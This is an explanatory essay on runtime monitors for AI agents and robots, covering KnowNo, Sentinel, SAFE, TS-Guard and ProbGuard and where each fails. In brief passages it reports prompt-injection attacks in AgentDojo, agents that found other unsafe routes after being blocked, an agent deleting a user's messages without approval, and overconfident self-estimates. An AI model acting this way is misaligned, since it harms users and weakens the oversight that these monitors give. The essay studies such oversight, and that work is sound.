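A violation rate counts every violation equally, regardless of the harm it causes. Suppose one assistant sends an unwanted reminder, wasting $5 of its owner's time, in 1 of 100 runs. Another deletes a database worth $1 million in 1 of 100,000 runs. The average loss per run is 5 cents for the first and $10 for the second, which is 200 times higher even though the second commits violations 1,000 times less often. In a test of 10,000 runs, the first would commit about 100 violations, while the second would have about a 90% chance of committing none.

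Even the average is misleading for an owner who could not survive losing the database. At 100 runs a day, the second assistant has a 31% chance of deleting it within a year. Across many owners, some such losses are almost certain. Yang and colleagues point out that if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, even a failure rate of one in a billion could produce many failures.

AISI's 8.2% also combines actions of very different severity. The 10 affected runs contained 19 separate cases, and AISI found no evidence that any of them had caused real-world harm. Zero harmful runs in 122 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, even if the runs had been independent. AISI adds that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

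Developers can set a separate limit on the failure rate for each level of severity, with the strictest limits for irreversible harm, but the strictest limits are the hardest to verify. If an owner would accept one deleted database in ten million runs, it would take 30 million runs without a deletion to support the claim that an agent meets that limit. Making the failure less severe may be much easier. Railway's 48-hour period for undoing deletions gives the owner time to recover the data, although it does not make an agent less likely to delete a database.

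## Checking an action before it is taken

An undo period limits the damage after an agent deletes something. Operators can also step in earlier, because the program that carries out the model's requests can check each one first and hold it back if necessary.

Researchers have tried five kinds of check. A robot can ask a person when several actions seem plausible. The software can sample several actions and compare them. The model can estimate its own chance of success. A second model can predict what the action will do, or judge directly whether it is safe. A check's *detection rate* is the share of bad actions or runs that it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of good ones that it flags. Both rates are needed to judge a check, because one that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

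### Asking for help when several actions are plausible

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask the user to clarify an instruction. In the paper's example, a user tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

KnowNo gives a language model the instruction and a written description of the scene. The model writes four possible next steps, labeled A to D, and the software adds E for any step not listed. The software then asks the model which option is right and records the probability of each letter. Comparing letters works better than comparing whole sentences, because a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer sentence tends to score lower even when it describes the better action.

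The software still needs a cutoff that separates plausible options from implausible ones. KnowNo sets it with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses earlier cases with known answers. Suppose a developer wants the right option to pass the cutoff at least 80% of the time and has nine earlier requests for which a person has marked the right step. From highest to lowest, the model gave those right steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.72, 0.65, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.08. The developer takes the eighth number, 0.30, as the cutoff. The robot then acts if exactly one option passes, and asks otherwise:

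| New request | Most probable options | Options that pass | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl in the microwave | Plastic bowl 0.55, metal bowl 0.38 | Both | Asks |
| Fetch the parcel | Front porch 0.90, hallway 0.06 | Front porch | Acts |
| Put the knife away | Drawer 0.45, knife block 0.25 | Drawer | Acts |

The eighth number is the right cutoff because, if the new request comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the probability assigned to its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten. It therefore has an eight in ten chance of ranking eighth or higher, and so of reaching the cutoff.

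In general, the developer has $N$ calibration cases and accepts an error rate of $\epsilon$. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the probability of its right answer, and $\hat{q}$ is the score that ranks $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$ from the bottom. The set $C$ of options that pass contains every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$, and the guarantee is:

$$P(\text{right option} \in C) \ge 1-\epsilon$$

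This holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, as long as the other assumptions are true, but a weaker model makes the robot ask for help more often. Ren and colleagues tried KnowNo with GPT-3.5, which was biased against options A and B. It still met the 85% target, but it would have needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM-2L.

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the set of options. It extends to the robot's actions only if the person picks the right option when asked, the scene description is correct, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, the target was 85%. The robot had the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in 76%. Without help, it had the right plan in 62% and completed the task in 51%.

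The guarantee is also an average over all requests. If 15% of requests involved microwaves, a robot could get all of those wrong and still meet an 85% target by getting the rest right. The guarantee also depends on new requests resembling the calibration cases. If a household calibrates its robot when all its dishes are plastic and then buys a steel bowl, the old cutoff may let through too few options, and the calculation would not reveal the problem.

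An error rate of 15% would be far too high for dangerous actions, and lowering it takes more data. Allowing only one error in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the robot can keep the guarantee only by letting every option pass and asking for help every time. Ren and colleagues labeled 400 cases per experiment, which took 1.5 hours for single decisions and about four hours for longer tasks. They also used a stricter guarantee, which holds with 99% confidence for the calibration set actually collected, rather than on average over all the sets a developer might have collected. To be that confident of an 85% success rate with 400 cases, the developer has to aim for about 89%.

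Long tasks need a further change because errors add up over the steps. An agent's actions also affect which situations it meets later, so the steps can't be treated as independent samples from one distribution. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. It scores each calibration task by the lowest probability the model gave to the correct action at any step, and the resulting cutoff covers all the steps together.

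A robot arm used this version to sort three toy food items according to a person's preferences, some of which it had not been told. With a target of 75%, it completed 74% of the trials, compared with 38% without help. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. An owner who gets that many questions may soon stop reading them carefully, and then the assumption that help is reliable would no longer hold.

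Later work tries to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the planning model so that fewer options pass the cutoff, and reports smaller sets and fewer requests for help than its baselines. *CommCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to messages between cooperating agents.

### Comparing several draws

An uncertain agent will often choose a different action if it chooses again. The software can estimate this uncertainty by sampling several actions for the same situation, without carrying any out, and measuring how much they differ.

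Measuring only how much sampled actions vary works poorly for robots. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right will produce different movements when sampled repeatedly, and both may be fine. Problems arise when its successive plans switch from left to right and back again. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) presents Sentinel, a monitor designed to detect this kind of switching.

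Sentinel watches robots that plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and plan again. Two successive plans therefore overlap. For each plan, the software draws a whole batch of possible sequences, compares the old batch with the new one over the stretch they share, and adds up the differences:

$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} D(\bar{\pi}_{ik}, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k})$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ are the older and newer distributions over the same future movements, $D$ measures the distance between them, $k$ is the number of movements the robot makes before it replans, and $j$ is the number of times it has replanned so far. The alarm goes off when $\eta_t$ passes a level that 95% of successful runs stay below.

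In a simulation where two robots had to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes, this comparison detected 99% of the failures, with a false alarm rate of 7%. Measuring only the spread of the draws detected 28% of them, with no false alarms.

The comparison did much worse on failures in which the robot kept to its plan, such as standing still or drifting steadily off course, detecting only 44% of them. Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run to a model such as GPT-4o to check whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two methods detected 93%, but raised seven more false alarms per 100 successful runs. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a robot that is stuck but too slow for one about to knock over a glass.

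In tests on a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel flagged all ten failed runs and one of ten successful ones. Catching all ten failures is encouraging, but a monitor that misses a quarter of all failures would still do so about 6% of the time. The alarms came 9.6 seconds into the run on average, and Agia and colleagues describe Sentinel as detecting failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

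Drawing many actions also slows a robot down. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting failures in vision-language-action models (VLAs), found that two such models took 1.5 and 2.2 times as long when they drew ten actions instead of one. The method in *SAFE* needs only one draw. It takes the numbers inside the VLA just before the model produces a movement and passes them to a small neural network, trained on successful and failed runs to compute a failure score. This adds less than a millisecond.

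The test covered four combinations of VLA and simulator, using tasks that were not in the detector's training data. SAFE's score was higher in a random failed run than in a random successful one 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best measure of spread among ten draws reached 71%. Measures based on the VLA's token probabilities reached 54% to 62%, but worked with only two of the four combinations. SAFE needs failed runs and access to the VLA's internals. Failed runs are easy to collect in a simulator, but harder to collect where failures break things.

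Both monitors set their alarm levels with conformal prediction, but here the guarantee limits false alarms. If the chosen rate is 5%, at most 5% of successful runs will set off the alarm, provided they resemble the calibration runs. An alarm that never went off would also satisfy this guarantee. Agia and colleagues note that a guarantee about detecting failures would require failed runs for calibration too.

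### Why agreement does not mean safety

Sentinel's weakness with consistent failures applies to any agent. An assistant that always deletes old messages without asking will propose the same deletion in every draw. Ren and colleagues tried to measure a model's uncertainty by prompting it 20 times for each scenario, with a different random selection of example tasks each time. In some scenarios, the model never chose the right option.

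A check that draws several actions from the agent and compares them also depends on where the draws begin. Suppose an assistant concludes in one run out of ten that "clean up my inbox" means delete, and then deletes the messages 90% of the time. If the software draws five actions after the agent has reached that conclusion, there is a 59% chance that all five are deletions. If it repeats the reasoning from the beginning each time, about nine draws in ten leave the messages alone, and the proposed deletion stands out. The second method is much better at catching an unlucky run, but the agent has to reason five more times before it acts.

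### Asking the agent how likely it is to succeed

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage would take less computation. Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence stated at the end of a run did little to help choose which runs to check. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) also asked for confidence before and during the run, when a warning could still prevent some of the damage.

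Their agents attempted 100 difficult programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where a repair typically changes about four files. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success. Depending on the stage, it received only the task and the existing code, the agent's work so far, or the finished repair. The table gives the average estimates:

| Model | Actual success | Estimate at 25% of the run | At 50% | At 75% | After the run |
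|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The confidence estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and the averages for the two groups stayed within five percentage points of each other. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell slightly further in the successful runs. A model that cut its estimate by a fixed fraction at every checkpoint, whatever the agent had done, would produce much the same pattern, so the decline is weak evidence that the models were responding to accumulating errors. An operator who stopped every run in which confidence dropped would stop good runs about as often as bad ones.

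The estimates made before the run separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterward, even though the model had less information. The difference was small and could be due to chance, but one example suggests how it could arise. Before an agent tried to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser, the model gave it a 45% chance of success and noted that the agent might not know the setting's exact name. After reading the finished change, which looked plausible but failed, the model gave 82%.

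Asking the model to look for bugs made it more cautious. The share of failed repairs that it rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per estimate rose from 23 to 52 cents. In one case, the model rated a repair at 85% in an ordinary review, but at 25% when asked to look for bugs, after finding that another part of the program would discard the new information. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, estimates fell equally for good and bad repairs, and rescaling the original estimates would have improved their calibration more than the bug search did. For the other two models, estimates fell further for bad repairs than for good ones, but this difference could be due to chance.

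A second opinion from another model helped less than one might expect, because the models were usually wrong when they agreed. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those predictions were correct. When the models looked for bugs in finished repairs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) tested whether a supervising agent could predict the results of repeating a data analysis. The agent reviewed an analysis and estimated how many of 100 repetitions, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would reach a more positive conclusion. Its estimates were not accurate enough to replace real repetitions. Their correlation with the real results was 0.34 when the data contained a real effect and only 0.18 when they did not, and most estimates lay between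 30 and 70.

All of these questions are about whether an action will succeed, so an assistant about to delete a thousand messages might truthfully report a 95% chance of a tidy inbox. To be useful as a safety check, the question would have to be whether the user had agreed to the deletion.

### Simulating the result

Another approach is to predict what an action will do. This is especially attractive on the web, where an agent often can't undo a click and try another.

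Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, present WebDreamer, which works in four steps:

1. The agent looks at a screenshot and proposes several actions, then drops the irrelevant ones.
2. A language model describes in words how the page would change after each remaining action.
3. A language model scores each predicted result as 1 if it would complete the task, 0.5 if it is on the right track and 0 if it is wrong, and the software averages several such scores.
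4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average.

For example, an agent looking for a computer disk in an online shop could click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics" scored highest in the simulation, at 0.8.

With GPT-4o in all the roles, simulating actions before taking them raised the success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on VisualWebArena, a set of copied websites, and from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks on live sites. On the copied sites, a task took about 180 to 234 seconds, compared with 68 to 88 seconds for an agent that acted without simulating. A third agent, which tried different clicks on the site and went back, succeeded slightly more often, at 26.2%, but took 749 to 972 seconds. It also depended on resetting the website after each attempt, which isn't possible with a real shop.

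These results depended on a good simulator. When Gu and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, as the simulator instead of GPT-4o, success on VisualWebArena was 17.2%, no better than without simulation. After they trained the small model on 3.1 million examples of what happens after a click, success rose to 21.9%.

WebDreamer was built to complete tasks, so its scoring would have to change before it could serve as a safety check. If a user only wants to know the price of a dozen eggs, a predicted order confirmation should score 0 even though it looks like progress. A simulator can also miss the rare outcomes that a safety check needs to catch. If "Continue" leads to an order summary in 98 shops out of 100 and places the order in the other two, a simulator that always predicts the summary is right 98% of the time but misses both orders. A simulator might do better if the page gives a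 hint, such as small print above the button.

### Classifying proposed tool calls

A *guardrail model* judges whether an action is safe without first making a detailed prediction. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained one called TS-Guard for agents that act through tools. Before each tool call, TS-Guard receives the user's request, the history, the tool descriptions and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is linked to instructions that an attacker has planted, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

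Researchers trained TS-Guard from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using reinforcement learning. The model wrote many answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each answer covered three questions and earned a third of a point for each one it got right.

The table shows the results when a rating of either "controversial" or "unsafe" counts as an alarm. The last column follows from the accuracy and detection rates that Mou and colleagues report:

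| Test | Kind of danger | Unsafe calls detected | Safe calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | Harmful requests from the user | 97% | 46% |
| ASB | Planted instructions, often using malicious tools | 94% | 4% |
| AgentDojo | Planted instructions, using ordinary tools | 89% | 7% |

For comparison, GPT-4o in the same role detected every unsafe call in AgentDojo, but it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones.

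The operator can reduce false alarms by blocking only the calls rated "unsafe". In AgentDojo, fewer than 1% of safe calls would then set off an alarm, but the detection rate would fall to 53% because TS-Guard rated more than a third of the unsafe calls as only "controversial".

Even a modest false alarm rate can produce many false alarms. At 7.4% per call, the unrounded figure for AgentDojo, a run with 20 independent safe calls would have a 79% chance of at least one. If one call in 1,000 is unsafe, 10,000 calls would produce about nine correct alarms and 740 false ones. The rate may be lower in everyday use, because AgentDojo's histories often contain attacks, which make guardrail models more likely to flag harmless calls. An operator who plans to send every alarm to a person should therefore measure the rate on ordinary work first.

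Letting the agent choose again after an alarm can work better than ending the run. With GPT-4o as the agent and no guardrail, attackers in AgentDojo reached their goal 56% of the time, and the agent completed 27% of the users' tasks. When an alarm ended the run, attacks succeeded 1% of the time, but completed tasks fell to 21%. When the software instead returned TS-Guard's analysis to the agent and let it choose again, attacks still succeeded only about 1% of the time, and completed tasks rose to 43%. The explanation in the analysis seems to be important, because in a test on ASB with another agent, attacks succeeded 7% of the time when the agent received the full analysis and 26% when it received only the rating.

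Each check takes 1.36 seconds, so checking 20 calls adds about 27 seconds. This delay hardly matters for an assistant that sorts email, but even one check could be too slow for a moving robot.

A blocked agent can also find another way to do damage. In an experiment that Dantas and colleagues describe on τ-bench, the customer service test, software blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This looks quite different from the AgentDojo result. An agent may recover more easily when it only has to ignore an attacker than when its own approach to the task breaks the rules. So far, the finding comes from one study.

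TS-Guard's detection rates also may not fully apply to accidents like those with virtual assistants. Summer Yue's request about her inbox was harmless and nobody had attacked her agent, so the correct answer to the first two questions would have been no. TS-Guard would have had to detect from the history that she had not approved the deletions, but its training examples were mostly harmful requests and planted instructions. If compaction had already removed her instruction from the history, TS-Guard would not have received it either, unless the operator stored the user's rules separately.

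### Doubt, confident mistakes and delayed consequences

Which check is worth its cost depends on why the agent is about to fail:

| Check | Doubt between options | Confident mistake | Delayed consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a person (KnowNo) | Detects it well if calibration cases resemble use | Usually misses it | Misses it unless the right next step prevents the harm |
| Comparing draws | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it if every draw makes the same omission |
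| Self-reported confidence | Weak signal | Weak signal | Weak signal |
| Simulated result | Can help choose | Detects it if the simulator knows better than the agent | Only within the steps it simulates |
| Guardrail model | Not designed for it | Detects the kinds it has learned | Only if the history already shows the danger |

A web agent that reads every date with the month first can be confidently wrong. If "5/3" means 5 March, the agent still gives "3 May" a high probability, proposes it in every draw and would probably report high confidence in it. With KnowNo, if such mistakes were rarer in the calibration cases than the accepted error rate, the cutoff could stay too high for the right date to pass, and the agent would act without asking. If they were more common, the cutoff would fall and the agent would ask more questions about all tasks, including those without dates. A simulator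 or guardrail model could catch the mistake, but only if it reads dates differently from the agent, which a copy of the same model probably would not.

When the robot leaves a pot on the stove to fetch a parcel, the danger grows with time, which makes it hard to detect before the robot leaves. The user has asked for the parcel, so going to the porch may be the only option that passes KnowNo's cutoff, and every draw may produce it. A one-step simulation would correctly predict a robot on the porch and a lit burner in the kitchen, which breaks no rule yet. Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer worked best when it simulated only one step ahead, and simulating more steps would add predictions that could be wrong. A guardrail model could detect the lit burner from the history, but whether the robot breaks the ten-minute limit depends on how long the errand takes. Estimating that requires data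 on how similar errands have gone, which forecasts learned from past runs use.

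## Predicting violations with a learned Markov model

ProbGuard, the monitor that Wang, Poskitt and colleagues designed around the stove example, uses records of past runs to estimate the probability that the current run will stay safe. If a robot came back late from one errand in five, for example, its owner has reason to worry as soon as it goes out with a burner on. The team first posted ProbGuard in August 2025 as Pro2Guard.

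### Rules that somebody writes in advance

Many runtime monitors check an agent against fixed rules. In *AgentSpec* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and Sun, who also worked on ProbGuard, present a small language for writing these rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. For example, when an assistant is about to make a payment, the monitor can check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if so, ask the user to confirm.

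Such rules work well if someone has written the right ones. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by household agents in its tests. Checking a rule took milliseconds.

The stove is harder to cover with a rule. If the rule repeats the ten-minute limit, the monitor has nothing to act on until the time is almost up, and by then the robot may be at the far end of the garden. A stricter rule could forbid the robot to leave the kitchen while a burner is on. That rule would take effect early enough, but it would also stop the robot from carrying a plate to the next room.

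Wang and colleagues argue that writing good rules by hand takes expert knowledge of each new setting, and that rules written by a language model may be incomplete or wrong. A test cited by Dantas and colleagues provides some evidence for the second point. When GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of its translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning.

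### From runs to states and counts

ProbGuard also needs a safety rule, but the rule can describe the final danger and leave out the steps that lead to it. In the notation of temporal logic, the stove rule is:

$$\mathbf{AG}\,\neg(\text{stove on} \land \neg\,\text{in kitchen} \land \text{elapsed} \ge T)$$

**AG** means "at every moment of every possible run", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Under this rule, the stove must never be on when the robot is outside the kitchen and the time limit $T$ has passed.

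The three parts inside the brackets are *predicates*, or yes-or-no questions. Their answers at one moment form an *abstract state*, such as "stove on, robot outside, limit not yet passed". Three predicates allow at most eight states, and ten would allow at most 1,024. The software discards everything else, including the agent's reasoning and the user's words, so a long run becomes a short sequence of states.

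The software then counts the transitions between states in the recorded runs. If state $i$ occurred $n_i$ times and was followed by state $j$ $n_{ij}$ times, the simplest estimate of the transition probability from $i$ to $j$ is $n_{ij}/n_i$. The states and these probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

A count of zero can be misleading. Suppose the robot has gone out with the stove on 14 times and always returned in time. The simple estimate gives a zero chance of a late return, so the monitor would treat these errands as perfectly safe. ProbGuard avoids this by adding one imaginary observation to each possible transition, a method known as *Laplace smoothing*:

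$$\hat{P}(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow state $i$. With two possible outcomes, returning in time or staying out too long, the estimated risk after 14 safe errands is 1/16, or about 6%. After three safe errands it is 1/5, so the monitor is more cautious when it has little data. The developer also lists impossible transitions, which keep a probability of zero. For example, a robot can't go from standing in the kitchen to having been away for ten minutes in a single step.

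This approach still takes some manual work. Wang and colleagues needed about 200 lines of code to define the states for household robots and about 250 for cars.

### The chance of staying safe

Suppose past runs of a cooking task give the following probabilities. To keep the example simple, each absence from the kitchen counts as one step, and the danger is over once the robot turns off the stove.

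| Present state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, stove on | Stove off | 20% |
| In the kitchen, stove on | In the kitchen, stove on | 70% |
| In the kitchen, stove on | Away, stove on | 10% |
| Away, stove on | In the kitchen, stove on | 80% |
| Away, stove on | Time limit exceeded | 20% |

Let $x$ be the probability that the run stays safe if the robot is now in the kitchen with the stove on, and $y$ the same probability if it is away. A run is certainly safe once the stove is off and certainly unsafe once the limit has passed, so:

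$$x = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.7x + 0.1y \qquad\qquad y = 0.8x + 0.2 \times 0$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives $0.22x = 0.2$. The probability of staying safe is therefore about 91% in the kitchen and 73% away from it.

At a single step in the kitchen, the chance of leaving and then exceeding the limit is 10% of 20%, or 2%. The overall risk is 9% because the robot usually spends several steps with the stove on and may leave at any of them.

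With a threshold of 90%, the monitor does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen and intervenes once the robot is away with the stove on, when there may still be minutes to turn back. If the agent states its plan first, the monitor may be able to intervene even earlier. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the robot is planning to leave and the estimated probability of staying safe is 86%, so the monitor warns the robot before it goes.

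A small change in the estimates can greatly affect how often the monitor intervenes. If the robot leaves the kitchen at 12% of its steps instead of 10%, and stays there at 68%, the figure for the kitchen drops from 90.9% to 89.3%. The monitor would then interrupt the robot whenever it cooked.

ProbGuard doesn't update the chain during use, so each state has one fixed probability of staying safe. Choosing a threshold therefore selects the states in which the monitor will intervene, and a person could have written the same list of states as a set of rules. The developer can use past runs to justify including a state and can easily lengthen or shorten the list by changing the threshold.

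Because the chain is fixed, the software can also calculate every probability in advance. Wang and colleagues found that a new calculation took 430 milliseconds on average, while looking up a stored result took less than 50 milliseconds in chains of up to 32 states.

### Halting and re-prompting

When the probability of staying safe falls below the threshold, ProbGuard can halt the agent, alert a person or add a warning to the agent's prompt. Wang and colleagues call the last option re-prompting. The warning identifies the rule at risk, the current state and the transition that makes a violation likely. The agent then chooses again, but it can ignore the warning and carry out its original plan.

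The researchers tried halting and re-prompting on simulated household tasks from SafeAgentBench, with a ReAct agent that used GPT-4o mini at temperature zero. They recorded 30 runs of each task to learn a Markov chain. In the table, the last two columns follow from the reported rates and compare each setting with the unmonitored agent:

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe outcomes remaining | Completions remaining |
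|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 100% | 100% |
| Halt | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 72% | 82% |
| Halt | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 53% | 69% |
| Halt | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13% | 34% |
| Halt | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 6% | 18% |
| Re-prompt | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% | 35% | 80% |

A monitor that halted runs at random before they began would reduce unsafe outcomes and completions by the same proportion. Halting with ProbGuard did better than this at every threshold, but only slightly at the 30% threshold, where 72% of the unsafe outcomes and 82% of the completions remained.

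Re-prompting the agent preserved far more of its usefulness than halting it at the same threshold. But about one run in seven was still unsafe with re-prompting, compared with one in 38 with halting. For a hazard like fire, an owner might reasonably prefer halting, even if it leaves many dinners unfinished.

With re-prompting, the agent completed 47.74% of its tasks, which is 80.4% of its original completion rate. Dantas and colleagues describe this as keeping task completion at 80.4%.

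Without monitoring, the rates of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, apart from rounding, which suggests that the researchers counted every run as one or the other. If the same categories apply to the monitored runs, about 38% of runs with re-prompting and 87% of runs with halting at 90% were neither unsafe nor complete. Re-prompting prevented many unsafe outcomes but did not increase the number of completed tasks.

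At the unmonitored rate, about 12 of the 30 training runs for one task would be unsafe. In a real kitchen, a person would have to stand by and stop the robot each time, so the recording would not show whether the robot would have returned to the stove by itself.

Wang and colleagues also compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, but mainly on token use and the work of writing rules. ProbGuard used 12.05% fewer tokens on average because it stopped unsafe runs earlier. The comparison doesn't establish whether a learned chain prevents more violations than well-written rules on the same tasks.

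### Warning times in driving

ProbGuard gave its longest warnings in a second test, in the Apollo driving simulator. Apollo's driving software combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and does not use a language model. The test therefore shows that the method can work on a different kind of system, but provides no direct evidence about LLM agents.

Traffic laws often set deadlines. One of the rules requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a light turning green if nothing is in the way. The car's position and speed don't show how long the light has been green, so the researchers added a countdown to the state. It starts at 100 when the light turns green and falls by one every tenth of a second. The countdown ends if the car moves in time. If the countdown reaches zero first, the car has broken the law.

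For each of seven scenarios, the researchers learned a chain from 30 runs and measured how many seconds before the violation the first warning came. They also tested REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule. Its results here are from its most sensitive setting:

| Scenario | Violation | ProbGuard, 30% threshold | ProbGuard, 70% threshold | REDriver |
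|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2 | Red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 3.30 s |
| 3 | Collision | 0.34 s | 23.87 s | 0.77 s |
| 4 | Red light | 0.01 s | 15.15 s | 3.53 s |
| 5 | Red light | 6.22 s | 21.06 s | 8.04 s |
| 6 | Collision | 12.57 s | 38.66 s | 1.71 s |
| 7 | Traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |

The 38.66-second warning is less impressive given the monitor's false alarms. Wang and colleagues also ran the monitor on safe drives, including lane changes and pedestrian crossings. At the 70% threshold, it flagged every safe drive, so its early warnings at that threshold don't help distinguish dangerous drives from safe ones. At the 50% threshold, the false alarm rate was still 75%.

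Only the 30% threshold produced no false alarms. At that threshold, the warnings came between 15.84 and 0.01 seconds ahead. In scenario 3, the warning came 0.34 seconds before the collision, and a car at 50 km/h travels less than five meters in that time. The warning in scenario 4 came even later, with less lead time than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needed for its calculation.

At that threshold, ProbGuard warned earlier than REDriver in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. We can't tell from these times which monitor is better without knowing REDriver's false alarm rate at its most sensitive setting. ProbGuard has a practical advantage because its threshold is always a probability. REDriver's threshold applies to speeds in one rule and distances in another, so the same number can be strict for one and lenient for the other.

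### How many runs the estimate needs

An estimate from a limited number of runs can be far from the true probability. Wang and colleagues describe the accuracy they would want with a *PAC* guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". If $\hat{P}$ is the estimated probability of staying safe and $P$ the true one, the guarantee is:

$$\Pr(|\hat{P} - P| \le \varepsilon) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 0.05. If the data collection and model building were repeated many times, at least 95% of the estimates should be within ten percentage points of the truth.

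For a single probability, a standard bound gives the number of independent runs that is certain to be enough:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2} = \frac{\ln 40}{0.02} \approx 185$$

With 30 runs, the same formula gives an error of up to 25 percentage points, so an estimate of 90% would be compatible with a true probability of 65%. The bound is cautious, and the real error will often be smaller, but a monitor that compares its estimate with a 90% threshold needs more precision than this.

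Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving models would need 185 to 1,016 runs for a guarantee on the probability that the monitor checks. For the household models, they use a stronger guarantee that covers a wide range of safety properties at once and requires 530 to 100,000 runs. They acknowledge that 30 runs is far fewer than either guarantee requires. They wanted to find out whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify it.

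The required number varies so much because some chains greatly amplify small errors. Suppose a car is estimated to have a 99.998% chance of staying in the same state at each step, a 0.001% chance of moving to safety and a 0.001% chance of committing a violation. Its estimated chance of ending safely is then 50%. If the true chance of a violation is 0.002% per step, the car's chance of ending safely is only 33%, although the estimate for that transition was off by only 0.001 percentage points.

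Apollo's cars behaved much like this, staying in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time. Errors could grow by a factor of between 10 million and 100 million, and the number of samples required rises with the square of that factor. For driving, the researchers therefore gave up smoothing and settled for the narrower guarantee.

In the stove example, 30 runs would contain about 14 absences with the stove on and about three violations, but there is a 6% chance that they would contain no violations. In that case, without smoothing, the monitor would treat every state as perfectly safe.

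The number of runs needed rises quickly with precision. The formula for a single probability gives about 18,400 runs for an error of at most one percentage point, and only 185 for an error of at most ten. But with a ten-point error, a robot with an estimated 90% chance of staying safe could have a true chance of 80%, which means it would break the rule in one run out of five.

### What more runs cannot fix

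The sample bounds apply only if the agent behaves like a Markov chain over the chosen states. They limit the error from having too few runs, but not the error from a poor choice of predicates.

In the stove example, the probability of staying safe is 73% whether the robot left 30 seconds or nine minutes ago, because the model's only information about time is whether the limit has passed. A developer could fix this by splitting the absence into the first five minutes and the time after that. Suppose the robot returns within the first five minutes 70% of the time and, if it is still away after that, returns before the limit one third of the time.

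These numbers give the same 20% overall chance of staying out too long. The probability of staying safe is still 91% in the kitchen and 73% at the start of an absence, but it drops to 30% after five minutes. With a threshold of 50%, the monitor would ignore short errands and intervene only in long ones. However, the model would have little data on long absences, because 30 runs would include only about four longer than five minutes. A countdown like the one in the driving test would track time still more closely but create many more states.

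The agent's history can cause a similar problem. Suppose that in one run out of six, the software has shortened the robot's history and dropped the ten-minute rule. The robot stays safe 99% of the time with the rule in its prompt and 50% without it. The abstract state is "in the kitchen, stove on" in both cases, so the learned chain gives the average, about 91%, which is too low for most runs and much too high for the runs without the rule.

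Ten thousand more runs would make the average more precise, but it would still be wrong for each individual run. Adding a predicate that records whether the rule is still in the prompt would solve the problem, if the developer thought of it. Wang and colleagues list this dependence on history as the main threat to their results.

The monitor's warnings also change the agent's behavior. The researchers learned the chain from runs without a monitor, so its probabilities may no longer apply once a warning is in the prompt. The same is true if the owner switches to a new model or moves the stove.

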